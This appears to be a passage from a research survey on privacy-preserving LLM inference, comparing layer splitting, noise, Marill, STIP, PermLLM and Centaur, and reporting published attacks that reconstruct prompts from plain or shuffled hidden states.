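They then tested long prompts, of the kind the lawyer would send, with Llama-3-8B split halfway, after layer 16. They used the 25 longest prompts from each of four public collections, two of medical consultations and two of programming problems. With the best settings, the token scores were 98 and 97 on the medical prompts and 92 and 95 on the programming ones. The longest prompt, a medical consultation of 4,112 tokens, scored 87. None of these long prompts was reconstructed perfectly, but the typical errors were near-synonyms, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", and stray fragments of other languages, which would give a reader of the reconstructed consultations little trouble.

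Two further results suggest that larger or different models are no safer. Llama-3.3-70B leaked more than the 8-billion-parameter model under the same settings, with a token score of 88 against 79 on one of the medical collections, although the attack took seven times as long. At the middle layer of Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter programming model, the attack recovered word for word 64% of the long prompts from one programming collection and half of those from the other.

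An attacker without the weights did worse, but still well. Most models in use are fine-tuned versions of a few public ones, and Dong, Meng and colleagues could identify a model's family from its hidden states almost perfectly. They then adapted the public model from that family to imitate the target and ran the same search. On a medical version of Llama-3, this got a token score of at most 43. They got better results by training a translation model to turn hidden states into text. On short prompts of the same kind as its training text, it scored 97. On long medical prompts with Llama-3.3-70B it scored 91, but on long programming prompts only 60, because its training text contained little like them. When this attack fails, it tends to leave out whole sentences.

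### The last layer

The 4% exact recovery rate after layer 32 might suggest that a cut at the very end is fairly safe. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (July 2026) tested such a cut on GPT-2 small. The attacker had the model's weights, and the prompts were ten tokens long, taken from ordinary web pages.

Because attention is causal, the attacker can recover the prompt one token at a time, starting with the first. At each position it searches for an embedding that reproduces the hidden state, lists the nearest real tokens, and runs the model on them to see which fits. The standard version recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts word for word. A slower version, which checked up to 10,000 candidates per position, recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. The program that Nikolaou and colleagues released with their proof recovered all of the first 100 prompts and was about 27 to 47 times as fast.

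Llama-2-7B is a much larger model, and its test prompts were longer, so the 97.5% and the 4% are not directly comparable. The search method probably explains part of the gap, since Dong, Meng and colleagues adjusted all positions at once, while this method settles each position before starting on the next. If so, the decline with depth in the earlier table reflects the attack as much as the model.

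Two other findings matter for anyone who relies on partial protection. First, the attacker can tell whether it has recovered the prompt without seeing the original. If every guessed token is right, running the guess through the model reproduces the hidden states almost perfectly, but the first wrong token makes the error jump. By the end of a prompt, the error was about ten orders of magnitude larger in failed cases than in successful ones. Second, the mistakes fell mostly on the words that matter least, such as "the", "and" and "of", whose embeddings lie close to many others. The method recovered names, technical terms and digits almost without fail, so an attacker would miss some words like "the" in the lawyer's contract but still recover the parties and the price.

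The study covers one small model and very short English texts, and it tested no defences.

### Adding noise

The obvious defence is to add random noise to the hidden states before sending them. Differential privacy is the formal version. It sets the noise so that a change in the input changes the probability of any given output by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

Luo and colleagues tested GPT-2 with an existing scheme that adds such noise to the token embeddings. Their first attacker's accuracy fell from between 94% and nearly 100% to between 5% and 7%, but the model stopped producing sentences and repeated the word "The".

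Dong, Meng and colleagues added noise to the hidden states at the middle layer of Llama-3-8B. They measured the model's usefulness with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. With ε at 5,000, the model lost only a little accuracy, and the translation attack worked as well as before. The formal privacy guarantee at that level is empty, since a factor of e^5,000 permits practically any difference. When they reduced the noise from a level that ruined the model, the attack began working again before the model did. They therefore found no setting at which the model was useful and the text was safe from the attack. Adding noise to the input embeddings gave the same result.

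Noise stopped the other attack, the search with known weights, even at the weakest level tested. So noise helps against an attacker who has only the weights, but not against one who can train on noisy examples. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits, which slightly changes every hidden state, barely affected the model or the translation attack.

Luo and colleagues also suggest that a coordinator could collect prompts of equal length from several users and submit them in random order, which would stop an attacker from matching its own tokens to the hidden states it sees. They doubt that this suits a live service, where participants control their own inputs. It would not help much with an open-weight model, because an attacker can produce pairs of tokens and hidden states by running the model itself. The attacker can also use vocabulary matching, trying candidate tokens one by one until the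 model reproduces the observed state. Later designs have replaced random noise with secret masks that the user can remove afterwards.

### Keeping the first and last layers at home

Layer splitting is easiest to justify for people who would otherwise send their text to a company in the clear. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a system for them. In the Mistral 7B version, a graphics card in the user's office runs the embedding lookup, the first two layers, the last two, and the final step that picks a token. A rented card in the cloud runs the 28 layers in between. A second version uses the 12-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo.

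This fixes the two worst features of Petals, because no outsider receives the embeddings or computes the scores for the next token. The office card needs only 2.0 gigabytes of memory for the smaller model and 4.9 for the larger.

Most of the delay comes from the network, because every new token requires a round trip to the cloud. One token took 120 milliseconds, of which 77 were spent on the network, 26 on the office card and 16 on the cloud card. To reduce the number of trips, Cunningham used a technique that guesses several tokens ahead so that the cloud can check them together. On average it gained only about a fifth to a quarter more tokens per trip, though it did better on program code, which is more repetitive. The system generated 8 to 9 tokens per second with the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with about 39 when the office card ran the whole model alone. With a different cloud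 provider, the split version reached 13 to 17.

At 8 tokens per second, a 100-token answer takes about 12 seconds, compared with about four and a half hours under PUMA. Cunningham estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 9 gigabytes in the office and run at about the same speed as the small one, because the data takes the same time to travel whatever the model's size.

Cunningham then tested how much of the text the cloud could recover, which designers of such systems rarely do. The test used a small classifier to predict each token from the hidden states that leave the office.

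| Layers in the office before the cut | Tokens named correctly |
|---|---|
| 2 | 58.8% |
| 4 | 44.3% |
| 6 | 44.8% |
| 8 | 34.8% |

Cunningham's figures are too weak to support the claim that extra layers add privacy with little delay. Each layer adds only about 3 milliseconds per token, but the classifier used to test privacy learned from about 880 examples, so it saw at most 3% of Mistral 7B's 32,000 vocabulary entries. Luo and colleagues gave even their weakest attacker one example of every token. Their second attacker, which had ample examples, still identified 84% of the tokens around the middle of Phi-3.5, whose vocabulary is almost the same size as Mistral's. Cunningham's test set had 221 tokens, and the results varied by about 10 points from run to run. Cunningham calls the numbers a lower bound and expects a better attacker to recover more.

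The privacy argument also depends on the cloud not having the weights of the office layers. Anyone can download Mistral 7B, so the cloud can get those weights unless the user fine-tunes the layers and keeps the new weights secret. Cunningham recommends this but did not test it, and the attacker in the experiment had the office weights.

Results from Dong, Meng and colleagues give some idea of how well secret fine-tuning protects prompts, though on other models. Fine-tuning badly hampered the search that relies on exact weights, as the score of 43 shows, but did much less against the translation attack. A translator trained only on hidden states from Llama-3.1 scored 79 on medical prompts and 41 on programming prompts when given hidden states from Llama-3, an earlier relative.

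The answer also needs protection, because the hidden states that return from the cloud are only two layers away from the final scores. Cunningham therefore advises adding layers at both ends.

Layer splitting still keeps readable text out of the cloud company's logs, which is an improvement for a firm that now sends its documents to a chatbot in plain text. But it is a poor basis for a lawyer's promise of confidentiality, because published methods can rebuild long texts from the data the cloud company holds.

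### Marill: the same cut without showing the hidden state

The user's machine can run the early layers and still hide what it sends out. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (Rathee, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, Marill, that does this by combining a layer split with secret sharing.

Marill is for companies that fine-tune an open-weight model on private data and want to keep the fine-tuned weights secret. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every layer, so all of them have to run under MPC. Marill changes only the last layers, so the early ones stay identical to the public model, and the user downloads them and runs them on the prompt in the clear. The user's machine then enters the hidden state into the MPC protocol as a secret input, and the user and the company compute the remaining layers together on secret shares.

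The company never sees the hidden state at the boundary, so it cannot run these attacks. This lets Rathee and colleagues prove security by simulation. If the company is the curious party, the simulator has almost nothing to generate, because the company receives no messages outside the MPC protocol, which they assume is secure. The user learns only the answer.

The public layers have to come first. Once data has passed through a private layer, the hidden state reveals something about the private weights, so no party may see it, and the slow nonlinear steps have to stay under MPC from there on. Interleaving public and private layers would therefore save little.

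With half of the 26 layers of a 3-billion-parameter model left public, inference ran about twice as fast and needed about half the traffic. With only four private layers, processing the prompt was more than six times as fast. The user's machine does more ordinary computation, but it saves more cryptographic work than it adds. On three tasks (chat, programming and translation), a model with only its upper half fine-tuned kept 93% to 100% of the performance of a fully fine-tuned one. Deleting layers did more harm. On the programming test, the fully fine-tuned model solved 61% of the problems, the one with only its upper half fine-tuned solved 56.7%, and one with half its layers removed solved 49.4%.

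Marill also speeds up the private layers. It can store the changes to a weight matrix as two thin matrices and keep them separate from the public weights, since multiplying a secret share by a public number needs no messages between the parties. For one typical layer size, this cuts the number of secret multiplications by a factor of 25. Marill can also merge attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own softmax, to reduce the number of softmaxes. Models combining Marill's techniques ran 3.6 to 11.3 times as fast as a fully fine-tuned model under the same protocols.

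The design creates one new risk for the company. A user who breaks the rules could submit a hidden state that corresponds to no text and study the answers to learn about the private weights. Rathee and colleagues propose that the user's machine also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the state came from real tokens without revealing them, but they did not measure the overhead.

Even with these savings, Marill is still slow compared with a split in the clear. Rathee and colleagues estimate that under Sigma, the fastest protocol they considered, the first token from a 7-billion-parameter model with a 1,024-token prompt takes about 6.5 minutes and 240 gigabytes of traffic. Halving the time leaves more than three minutes. The user must also be able to run the public half of the model, which for the lawyer's copy of DeepSeek-R1 would fill about 650 gigabytes of graphics memory.

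## Protocols that show one party shuffled hidden states, 2023 to 2024

Marill runs fewer layers in MPC, but in those layers it still computes softmax, GELU and layer normalisation on secret shares. Three protocols from 2023 and 2024 let one party compute these functions on the actual values, after another party has shuffled them into a secret order. STIP (December 2023) and Centaur (December 2024) give the shuffled values to a cloud company. PermLLM (May 2024) gives them to the user, whose own prompt produced them, so its shuffle protects the model's weights.

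*Towards Secure and Practical Machine Learning via Secret Sharing and Random Permutation* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) had already applied the idea to small neural networks. Two servers held secret shares of the data. At each nonlinear function, they shuffled their shares into the same order and sent them to a third server, which added them up, applied the function and returned the result as fresh shares. The method was up to five times as fast as the cryptographic methods the researchers compared it with. Three of the four researchers later wrote the PermLLM paper, and the STIP and Centaur papers rely on the 2021 privacy analysis.

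### Why a shuffled input gives a shuffled answer

GELU works on one number at a time, so shuffling its inputs only shuffles its outputs. It turns 2, 0 and 1 into 1.95, 0 and 0.84. If the inputs are reordered to 0, 1 and 2, it gives 0, 0.84 and 1.95. Anyone who knows the shuffle can restore the original order, but a machine can apply GELU without it.

Softmax also works on shuffled numbers, even though each output depends on all the inputs. It raises e to the power of each number and divides by the total, which is the same in any order. For 2, 0, 1 the total is 7.39 + 1 + 2.72 = 11.11, and the outputs are 0.67, 0.09, 0.24. For 0, 1, 2 they are 0.09, 0.24, 0.67. Layer normalisation also works, because the mean and spread of a row do not depend on its order, but the learned scale and shift for each column must be shuffled in the same order as the data.

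Softmax and layer normalisation treat each row of a matrix separately, so moving a number into a different row would change the totals of both rows. For these functions, a party can only reorder the numbers within each row and the rows themselves. For GELU, a party can move any number anywhere in the matrix.

Linear layers need a different method, which shuffles the weights to match the input. Suppose a weight matrix has the rows (1, 3), (5, 2) and (4, −1). Multiplying the input (2, 0, 1) by this matrix adds twice the first row to the third row, which gives (6, 5). The shuffled input (0, 1, 2) gives the same output if the rows are reordered to match, as (5, 2), (4, −1), (1, 3). Swapping the matrix's two columns as well changes the output to (5, 6), which is a shuffled input for the next step.

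A shuffle can be written as a square matrix π with a single 1 in each row and column and 0s elsewhere. Multiplying π by its transpose πᵀ gives the identity, so (xπ)(πᵀW) = xW. A machine can therefore run a chain of layers on shuffled data and weights without holding either in its true order.

Attention multiplies the queries Q by the keys K. If the same secret permutation π shuffles the columns of both, each dot product adds the same terms in a different order, so Qπ(Kπ)ᵀ = QKᵀ and the machine gets the true attention scores.

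### STIP

In *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol* (STIP), Yuan, Zhang and Li (2023) started from two of their own services, a campus security chatbot and an assistant for car cabins. For both, they had fine-tuned an open model on their own data and needed a cloud company to run it. STIP therefore has three parties: the developer, who owns the weights; the cloud company, which has the hardware; and the user, who has the prompt. They assume that the developer and the cloud company do not collude.

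1. The developer draws a random order for the d columns of the hidden states, three more orders for each layer, and one for the vocabulary.
2. The developer reorders the weights to match and sends the reordered model to the cloud. Users receive only the order for the hidden states' columns and the order for the vocabulary.
3. The user's machine looks up the embeddings of the prompt, reorders their columns and sends them to the cloud.
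4. The cloud runs the reordered model with its usual software.
5. The cloud returns the scores for the next token in shuffled vocabulary order. The user restores the order, picks a token, and sends its shuffled embedding for the next round.

STIP uses no secret sharing. After every layer, the cloud holds the whole N by d matrix of real values, with the rows in their true order and the columns in the same secret order for every row. The cloud also computes the true attention scores, because the shuffles cancel at that step. STIP's correctness proof depends on this cancellation.

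Yuan and colleagues considered shuffling the rows as well but rejected it for two reasons. A short prompt has few rows, so an attacker could try every order. Causal attention also needs a mask, a triangular pattern that blocks later positions, and the cloud would need this mask in the same shuffled order. Because the original pattern is public, the shuffled mask would reveal the order.

They also describe two ways the cloud could learn the column order. If it obtains both the true and shuffled embeddings of one prompt, it can match their columns, which exposes every later prompt shuffled in that order. It could also register as an ordinary user and receive the order from the developer. They propose changing the orders regularly, for every query if necessary, and running several copies of the model with different orders. The weights have extra protection because the developer never shares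 the three orders used inside each layer.

All this presupposes weights that the cloud has never seen, which rules out the lawyer's DeepSeek-R1.

The version of *STIP* that Yuan, Zhang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026 adds a trusted execution environment, hardware that isolates a computation from the machine's operator. This hardware looks up the embeddings, multiplies each row by a random number used only once, computes the first layer's softmax and the last layer's final normalisation, and restores the output.

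The addition is meant to protect the weights. Without it, a cloud that obtained a user's access could run the model itself or train a copy on its answers. It protects the prompt less, because layer normalisation removes any scaling of a row. By the designers' own proof, the cloud therefore holds shuffled, unscaled hidden states again after the first normalisation. Yuan and colleagues also warn that such hardware can leak information through side channels, including timing and memory access patterns.

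### PermLLM

In *PermLLM*, the model's provider has the weights and the user has the prompt. A helper prepares sets of random numbers, called triples, in advance and takes no part once the user starts typing. During the matrix steps, the hidden states exist only as shares held by the provider and the user, who use the triples to multiply them.

The provider multiplies by the same weights every time, so it can mask them once and reuse the masked copy. The parties mask only the newest row of the stored keys and values. The time per token therefore stays constant as the answer grows.

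At a nonlinear step, the user must get the real values in an order that only the provider and the helper know. Suppose the values are again 2, 0, 1. The provider's share is (5, 3, −2) and the user's is (−3, −3, 3).

1. In advance, the provider tells the helper the order, which moves the first number to the end. The helper draws two random lists, r = (4, 1, 2) and s = (1, 6, 3), and gives both to the user. It gives the provider only the shuffled r minus s, which is (0, −4, 1).
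2. The user subtracts r from its share and sends the result, (−7, −4, 1), to the provider.
3. The provider shuffles its own share and the user's message, and adds both to the helper's list. This gives (3, −2, 5) + (−4, 1, −7) + (0, −4, 1) = (−1, −5, −1).
4. The provider sends this to the user, who adds s and gets (0, 1, 2).

The user now has the shuffled values and can apply any function to them at ordinary speed. The two parties then run the same procedure with the reverse order, which leaves them with shares of the result in its true order. The provider has seen only masked numbers. (One passage in the PermLLM paper has the user choose the order, but the algorithms assign it to the provider, and a user who knew the order could simply undo it.)

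When the model finishes, the user receives the next-token scores in a shuffled vocabulary order. This protects the provider's embedding table, which a user could otherwise work out from many lists of scores. The user picks an entry but does not know which token it stands for, and asking the provider directly would reveal the token to the provider. So the user encrypts a list of 0s with a 1 at the chosen entry, and the provider multiplies it by the list of true token numbers under homomorphic encryption. The user decrypts the result to learn the token.

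The shuffled values do not endanger the prompt, since the user who sees them wrote it. PermLLM accepts that an attacker with enormous computing power could try all possible inputs until one produced the same set of numbers, but argues that its protocol avoids this problem because the provider never receives those numbers. The risk falls on the provider, because the user can study real intermediate values from its model, disguised only by the shuffle. The provider also chooses to make the layer normalisation scales public, which are less than 0.01% of the parameters, because this saves time.

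Secret sharing protects the prompt from the provider, but it is weaker in PermLLM than in the protocols of previous years. Graphics processors are slow at whole-number arithmetic in a ring, so PermLLM uses ordinary decimal numbers and hides each value under random noise about 100 times as large. A share can therefore make some secrets more likely than others, which a share in a ring could not. PermLLM acknowledges that this version lacks perfect security and notes that the protocol can use whole numbers instead, though it would run more slowly.

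Like Sigma's dealer, the helper could give away the prompt. Because it also knows the order, it could help the user unshuffle the values.

### Centaur

In *CENTAUR*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2024; a different team from Luo, Yu and Xiao, who attacked Petals) kept STIP's three parties but objected to exposing the attention scores. To test how much these scores reveal, they ran three published reconstruction attacks on the first layer of BERT-large and GPT-2 large. They measured success with ROUGE-L, which compares the word sequence of the reconstruction with the original and gives 100 for a perfect match. The best attack reached 100 on BERT-large with a set of questions and 97 on GPT-2 large with Wikipedia text. The worst reached 57 on both. The attacker had full access to the developer's part of the model, which the team considers unrealistically generous.

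Centaur combines shuffled weights with a secret-shared prompt.

1. The developer shuffles the weights and sends them to the cloud. The user receives the order of the d columns.
2. The user splits the prompt into two shares and sends one to the developer and one to the cloud. The user also supplies the multiplication triples, so the protocol needs no separate dealer.
3. In a linear layer, the developer and the cloud each multiply their own share by the shuffled weights. Both have these weights, so they exchange no messages.
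4. To multiply queries by keys, they use the triples. The shuffles cancel, as in STIP, but here the true scores exist only as shares. The two parties shuffle the columns of the score matrix while it is still in that form.
5. At each nonlinear step, the developer sends its share of the shuffled matrix to the cloud. The cloud adds the two shares, applies the function, splits the result into new shares and returns one of them.
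6. At the end, both parties send the user their shares of the shuffled output, and the user adds them up and restores the order.

The cloud sees the real values at each softmax, GELU and layer normalisation, but always shuffled. The developer sees only shares. The user acts as dealer, which is safer for the prompt than using an outside helper because the user has no reason to leak it. The prompt still stays private only if the developer and the cloud do not collude.

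Luo, Chen and colleagues presented Centaur at the ACL conference on language processing in July 2025.

### Who sees what

The table follows the designers' own descriptions.

| | STIP | PermLLM | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the original weights | Developer | Model provider | Developer |
| Knows the secret orders | Developer knows all; user knows those for input and output | Provider and helper | Developer; user knows the order of the d columns |
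| Secret-shared values | None | Hidden states, between provider and user | Prompt and hidden states, between developer and cloud |
| **Receives shuffled real values** | **Cloud** | **User** | **Cloud** |
| Real values that party sees | Embeddings and every layer's hidden states, shuffled; attention scores in true order | Inputs to every nonlinear step and the next-token scores, all shuffled | Inputs to every nonlinear step, shuffled |
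| What the shuffle protects | Prompt and weights | Weights | Prompt and weights |
| Parties that must not collude | Developer and cloud | Helper and either main party | Cloud and either other party |

If the shuffle were broken, the cloud company could read the lawyer's contract under STIP or Centaur. But under PermLLM the lawyer would learn something about the provider's model, and the contract would be no more exposed than before.

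### The number of possible orders

None of the three designs has a proof that the shuffled values reveal nothing. The designers mainly argue that an attacker would have to guess the order, and that there are far too many possible orders to try. Zheng and colleagues gave the simplest form of this argument in 2021, noting that even 20 numbers have 2.43 × 10¹⁸ possible orders.

The number of possible arrangements depends on the function. Suppose a matrix has two rows and three columns. Before a softmax, a party can shuffle the numbers within each row independently in 3! = 6 ways and can also swap the rows, which gives 2! × 6² = 72 arrangements. Before GELU, it can shuffle all six numbers together, which gives 6! = 720. For N rows and d columns, the counts are N!(d!)ᴺ for softmax and (Nd)! for GELU.

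In PermLLM, the attention scores for a new token form a matrix with a row for each of the h attention heads and a column for each of the n positions so far, which can be shuffled in h!(n!)ʰ ways. PermLLM assumes at least 32 heads, so even a one-token prompt has at least 32! possible arrangements, more than 2¹¹⁷. The 12-position question about Spain's most populated city has about 2¹⁰⁴⁰ with 32 heads, and a single hidden state of 4,096 numbers has more than 2⁴³²⁵⁰. For comparison, a standard encryption key has 2¹²⁸ possible values.

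Yuan and colleagues also count the possible shuffles. The cloud has one chance in d! of guessing the order of the user's embeddings, where d is the embedding dimension, 4,096 for Llama-2-7B. To undo the shuffle of the weights, it would have to find the right one of (d!)³ᴸ combinations, where L is the number of layers.

Luo, Chen and colleagues note that even the smallest hidden states they consider can be shuffled into 768! orders, too many for a computer doing 10¹⁸ operations a second to try in any reasonable time. Their count does not cover the softmax step, where the score matrix has one column per position. For a prompt of N tokens, the columns have only N! orders, or about 479 million for 12 tokens. Yuan and colleagues had rejected shuffling rows because it also allows only N! orders.

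A large number of possible orderings matters only if the attacker has to find the right one. Luo, Chen and colleagues went further than the other teams in testing this, running three reconstruction attacks on the shuffled values that Centaur's cloud would see. On GPT-2 large with Wikipedia text, the attacks scored 5.4, 6.4 and 0.4, averaged over the four kinds of value. They scored 5.2, 3.9 and 0.1 on random numbers, so the shuffled values were almost useless to them. On the same values unshuffled, they scored between 75 and 91.

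They then tried to recover the order of the columns in the hidden-state matrix. A classifier could not tell the columns apart by their statistical profiles, which were too similar after normalisation. They also ran search algorithms that started from a guessed order and improved it step by step, using clues such as the most frequent tokens. The best of these scored about 15. Even when they gave the algorithm the true score of each attempt, which a real attacker would not have, it reached only 28. They estimate that an attacker must put at least 75% of the columns in the right place before the text becomes readable.

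These tests are serious, but they cover only attackers who ignore the shuffle or try to undo it. In 2025, Thomas and colleagues broke designs of this kind by comparing shuffled hidden states with those of candidate tokens. The number of possible orders can also overstate the attacker's work. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an attack on shuffled stores of keys and values that reduces b! nominal orders to as few as b distinguishable states.

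### Distance correlation

The second argument is statistical, and the designers of STIP and Centaur both take it from Zheng and colleagues. It uses distance correlation, a measure of how closely two sets of vectors depend on each other. To estimate it, one takes n vectors, computes the distance between every pair, and does the same for their disguised versions. After subtracting row and column averages, this gives two tables of numbers, A and B, and the average of their products is

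V²(X, Y) = (1/n²) Σ AₖₗBₖₗ.

The distance correlation is V²(X, Y) divided by the square root of V²(X, X) · V²(Y, Y). It is 0 when the two sets are independent and high when vectors that were far apart before the disguise are still far apart afterwards.

The theorem compares two ways of disguising a vector x of length d. One multiplies x by a random d by d matrix A, as a linear layer would, and shuffles the result with π. The other multiplies x by a random d by 1 matrix B, which compresses the whole vector into one number. The theorem states that

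E[Dcor(x, xAπ)] ≤ E[Dcor(x, xB)],

where E stands for the average over the random matrices and orders. By this measure, a shuffled vector of 4,096 numbers is on average no more closely related to the original than a single number computed from it would be. Researchers had already used compression of this sort to publish sensitive data, and Yuan and colleagues and Luo, Chen and colleagues cite that work as evidence that the remaining leakage is acceptable. Zheng and colleagues add that split learning, where one party sees the hidden states in the clear, leaks far more by the same measure.

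Yuan and colleagues also measured leakage by distance correlation. For shuffled embeddings, it fell from 0.14 at 128 columns to 0.017 at 8,192, so larger models appear safer. A simpler disguise averaged above 0.6. Their two papers report the same averages for this disguise but describe it differently, as a random projection in 2023 and as random scaling of each column in 2026. The 2026 paper's formula for distance correlation also gives 0 for identical vectors and about 1 for unrelated ones, the reverse of the measure defined above. This is probably an error, because the reported values make sense only under the original definition, but it makes the measurements harder to check.

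Both sides of the theorem's inequality are averages, and a low average does not rule out that particular tokens are easy to recognise. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless describe the theorem as a worst-case bound on leakage, though they acknowledge that the guarantee is weaker than cryptographic secrecy. Luo, Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that Centaur cannot claim theoretical security, and they rely on the attack experiments instead.

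### The measured speeds

The three teams tested their protocols on models of about the same size but over very different networks. For comparison, the last row gives the Centaur paper's figures for PUMA, the three-server protocol described earlier.

| Protocol | Model | Network | Time per token | Traffic per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STIP | Llama-2-7B | Wired, about 10 ms delay | About 0.03 s | Not given |
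| STIP | Llama-2-7B | Wireless, about 250 ms delay | About 0.5 s | Not given |
| PermLLM | ChatGLM-6B | 1 Gb/s, 10 ms delay | About 3 s | About 20 MB |
| PermLLM | ChatGLM-6B | 100 Mb/s, 20 ms delay | About 7 s | About 20 MB |
| Centaur | LLaMA-7B, 8-token prompt | 20 Gb/s, 0.1 ms delay | 3 s | 390 MB |
| PUMA | LLaMA-7B, 8-token prompt | 20 Gb/s, 0.1 ms delay | About 200 s | 1.8 GB |

STIP is by far the fastest because the cloud does ordinary inference and exchanges one message with the user per token. A 100-token answer takes about three seconds with STIP, compared with a little over one second for the same model without protection, which took about 12 milliseconds per token. On the wireless connection, STIP takes about 51 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the network.

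STIP generates a token on the order of ten thousand times faster than PUMA on Llama-2-7B. Yuan and colleagues claim that its throughput is over a million times higher, at 3,738 tokens per second against 0.0033, but STIP's figure comes from processing 100 texts of 100 tokens each in one batch, while PUMA's corresponds to generating one token every five minutes.

PermLLM and Centaur both take about three seconds per token, but PermLLM does so on a connection with a twentieth of the bandwidth and a hundred times the delay. It saves time in the nonlinear steps, where the overhead comes only from shuffling and so hardly depends on which function the user computes. For a layer of a large model on the 1 Gb/s connection, PermLLM took 0.12 seconds, while PUMA took 11.5. PermLLM's tests ran ChatGLM-6B on a single server with a simulated network and prompts of 6 to 62 tokens, so they did not cover a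 document as long as the lawyer's.

On BERT-large and GPT-2 large, Centaur was 5.0 to 30.4 times as fast as three earlier MPC protocols, including PUMA and the system of Li and colleagues. With LLaMA-7B, its time rose to 6.8 seconds for the longest prompt tested. Centaur does not yet store keys and values between tokens, so it has to process the whole text again for each new token of the answer. For the lawyer's contract, that would mean processing thousands of tokens each time.

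All three protocols match the original model almost exactly, and none approximates a function. STIP's predictions agreed with the unprotected model's on all 10,000 samples for every model tested, up to 70 billion parameters. Centaur with BERT-large averaged 82.1 on five language tests, the same as the original model, while Li and colleagues' retrained model averaged 56.1.

STIP is also the only one of the three whose designers report a commercial deployment. For three months, it ran a proprietary 70-billion-parameter model that answered questions about private documents. It processed more than 100 million tokens at about 105 milliseconds each, 12% slower than the unprotected service. Yuan and colleagues take the absence of reported privacy incidents as a sign of robustness. But a cloud company could follow the protocol and secretly study the data it receives without causing an incident that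 anyone would report, so the deployment is good evidence of speed and reliability but very little evidence of privacy.

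## How shuffled hidden states were traced back to prompts, 2025

The security argument for STIP, PermLLM and Centaur was that a hidden-state matrix can be shuffled in too many orders for any attacker to find the right one. In May 2025, Thomas and colleagues showed that an attacker can recover the prompt without searching for the order. Using a method called vocabulary matching, they reconstructed nearly every test prompt word for word from the shuffled hidden states of two open-weight models.

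### One token at a time

Because attention is causal, an attacker who has the model can recover the prompt one token at a time instead of trying all 10⁶⁵ texts of the same length as the question about Spain's most populated city. The hidden state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the attacker can run the model on each vocabulary entry by itself and see which one produces the observed state. The second hidden state depends on the first two tokens. The attacker already knows the first and can identify the second in the same way, and so on to the end of the prompt.

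Each position needs at most V runs of the model, where V is the size of the vocabulary, so a prompt of N tokens needs at most V × N runs instead of Vᴺ. For the Spain question, V × N is about 3 million. Similarly, a lock with four ten-digit dials has 10,000 settings, but a thief who hears a click whenever a dial is right needs at most 40 tries.

Thomas and colleagues mention a similar attack from 2024 that recovered training texts from the updates participants exchange when they train a model together. Both attacks rely on causal attention and a finite vocabulary. As far as they know, nobody had tried to undo a shuffle of hidden states before.

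The attacker needs the weights, causal attention, different hidden states for different texts, and a run that closely reproduces the original one. If two tokens fitted equally well at every position, a 50-token prompt would leave 2⁵⁰ candidate texts, about a thousand trillion, and the search would again be impractical. Because of rounding, the attacker has to accept a close match instead of an exact one, so hidden states must be clearly separated as well as different. Thomas and colleagues had no proof that they are, only the evidence that the method worked.

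### Why shuffling did not stop it

A shuffle moves numbers around without changing them. Suppose a vocabulary had only three words, with these hidden states at the first position:

| Word | Hidden state | Same numbers in ascending order |
|---|---|---|
| contract | 2, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| price | 3, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 3 |
| lawyer | 2, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 2 |

A party that receives the shuffled numbers 1, 2, 0 doesn't know their original order, but it can still match them to "contract", the only candidate word whose numbers are 0, 1 and 2. The party can sort the received list and each candidate's list before comparing them, which cancels the effect of any shuffle.

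The shuffle would hide the word only if another word had the same three numbers in a different order. The attack on shuffled states therefore needs a stronger condition than the basic one, because hidden states must still differ after sorting. Rounding makes this harder to satisfy, since two nearly equal numbers can swap places in the sorted list.

A party can also shuffle the rows to hide which hidden state belongs to which position. An attacker can undo this because, with causal attention, exactly one row depends on only the first token, exactly one on only the first two, and so on. The attacker looks for a token that, placed first, matches one of the rows, then for a second token that matches one of the remaining rows, and continues through the prompt. This recovers both the text and the order of the positions. Yuan and colleagues had rejected row shuffling for STIP because a short prompt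 has few possible orders, but a long prompt is no safer against vocabulary matching.

Thomas and colleagues tested each kind of shuffle, then a combination that shuffles the values in each row in its own secret order and also shuffles the rows. PermLLM uses this combination before softmax and layer normalisation. It is the strongest shuffle they tested, because the attack works only if sorted hidden states differ across all positions as well as within one.

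### How often it worked

Thomas and colleagues ran their tests on Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have 2 and 8 billion parameters. For each setting, they took 1,000 prompts from educational web pages collected after both models' training data ended, and cut them to at most 50 tokens. A prompt counted as recovered only if every token was right.

| Hidden states taken after layer | 1 | 6 | 11 | 16 | 21 | 26 |
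|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, not shuffled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama, not shuffled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma, strongest shuffle | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Llama, strongest shuffle | 98.4% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 98.8% | 98.0% | 97.6% |

The strongest shuffle lowered the attack's success rate by at most 2.2 percentage points. Shuffling only the rows made practically no difference. When the attack failed to recover a full prompt, it usually still recovered much of the text.

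The depth of the layer also made little difference. The attack still recovered 99% of the shuffled prompts at layer 26, Gemma's last. In the earlier tests by Dong, Meng and colleagues, exact recovery from Llama-2-7B had dropped to 4% after the last layer. The models and prompts differ, but the contrast supports the suspicion that much of that drop came from the earlier search method.

Thomas and colleagues also examined the rare failures on unshuffled states. Most involved unexpected line breaks or hyphens, or accidentally repeated words, as in "the price price was high". Grammatical repetitions, such as "he had had an operation", caused no errors. The researchers attribute the failures to a shortcut they took to save time, and expect that searching the full vocabulary would avoid them.

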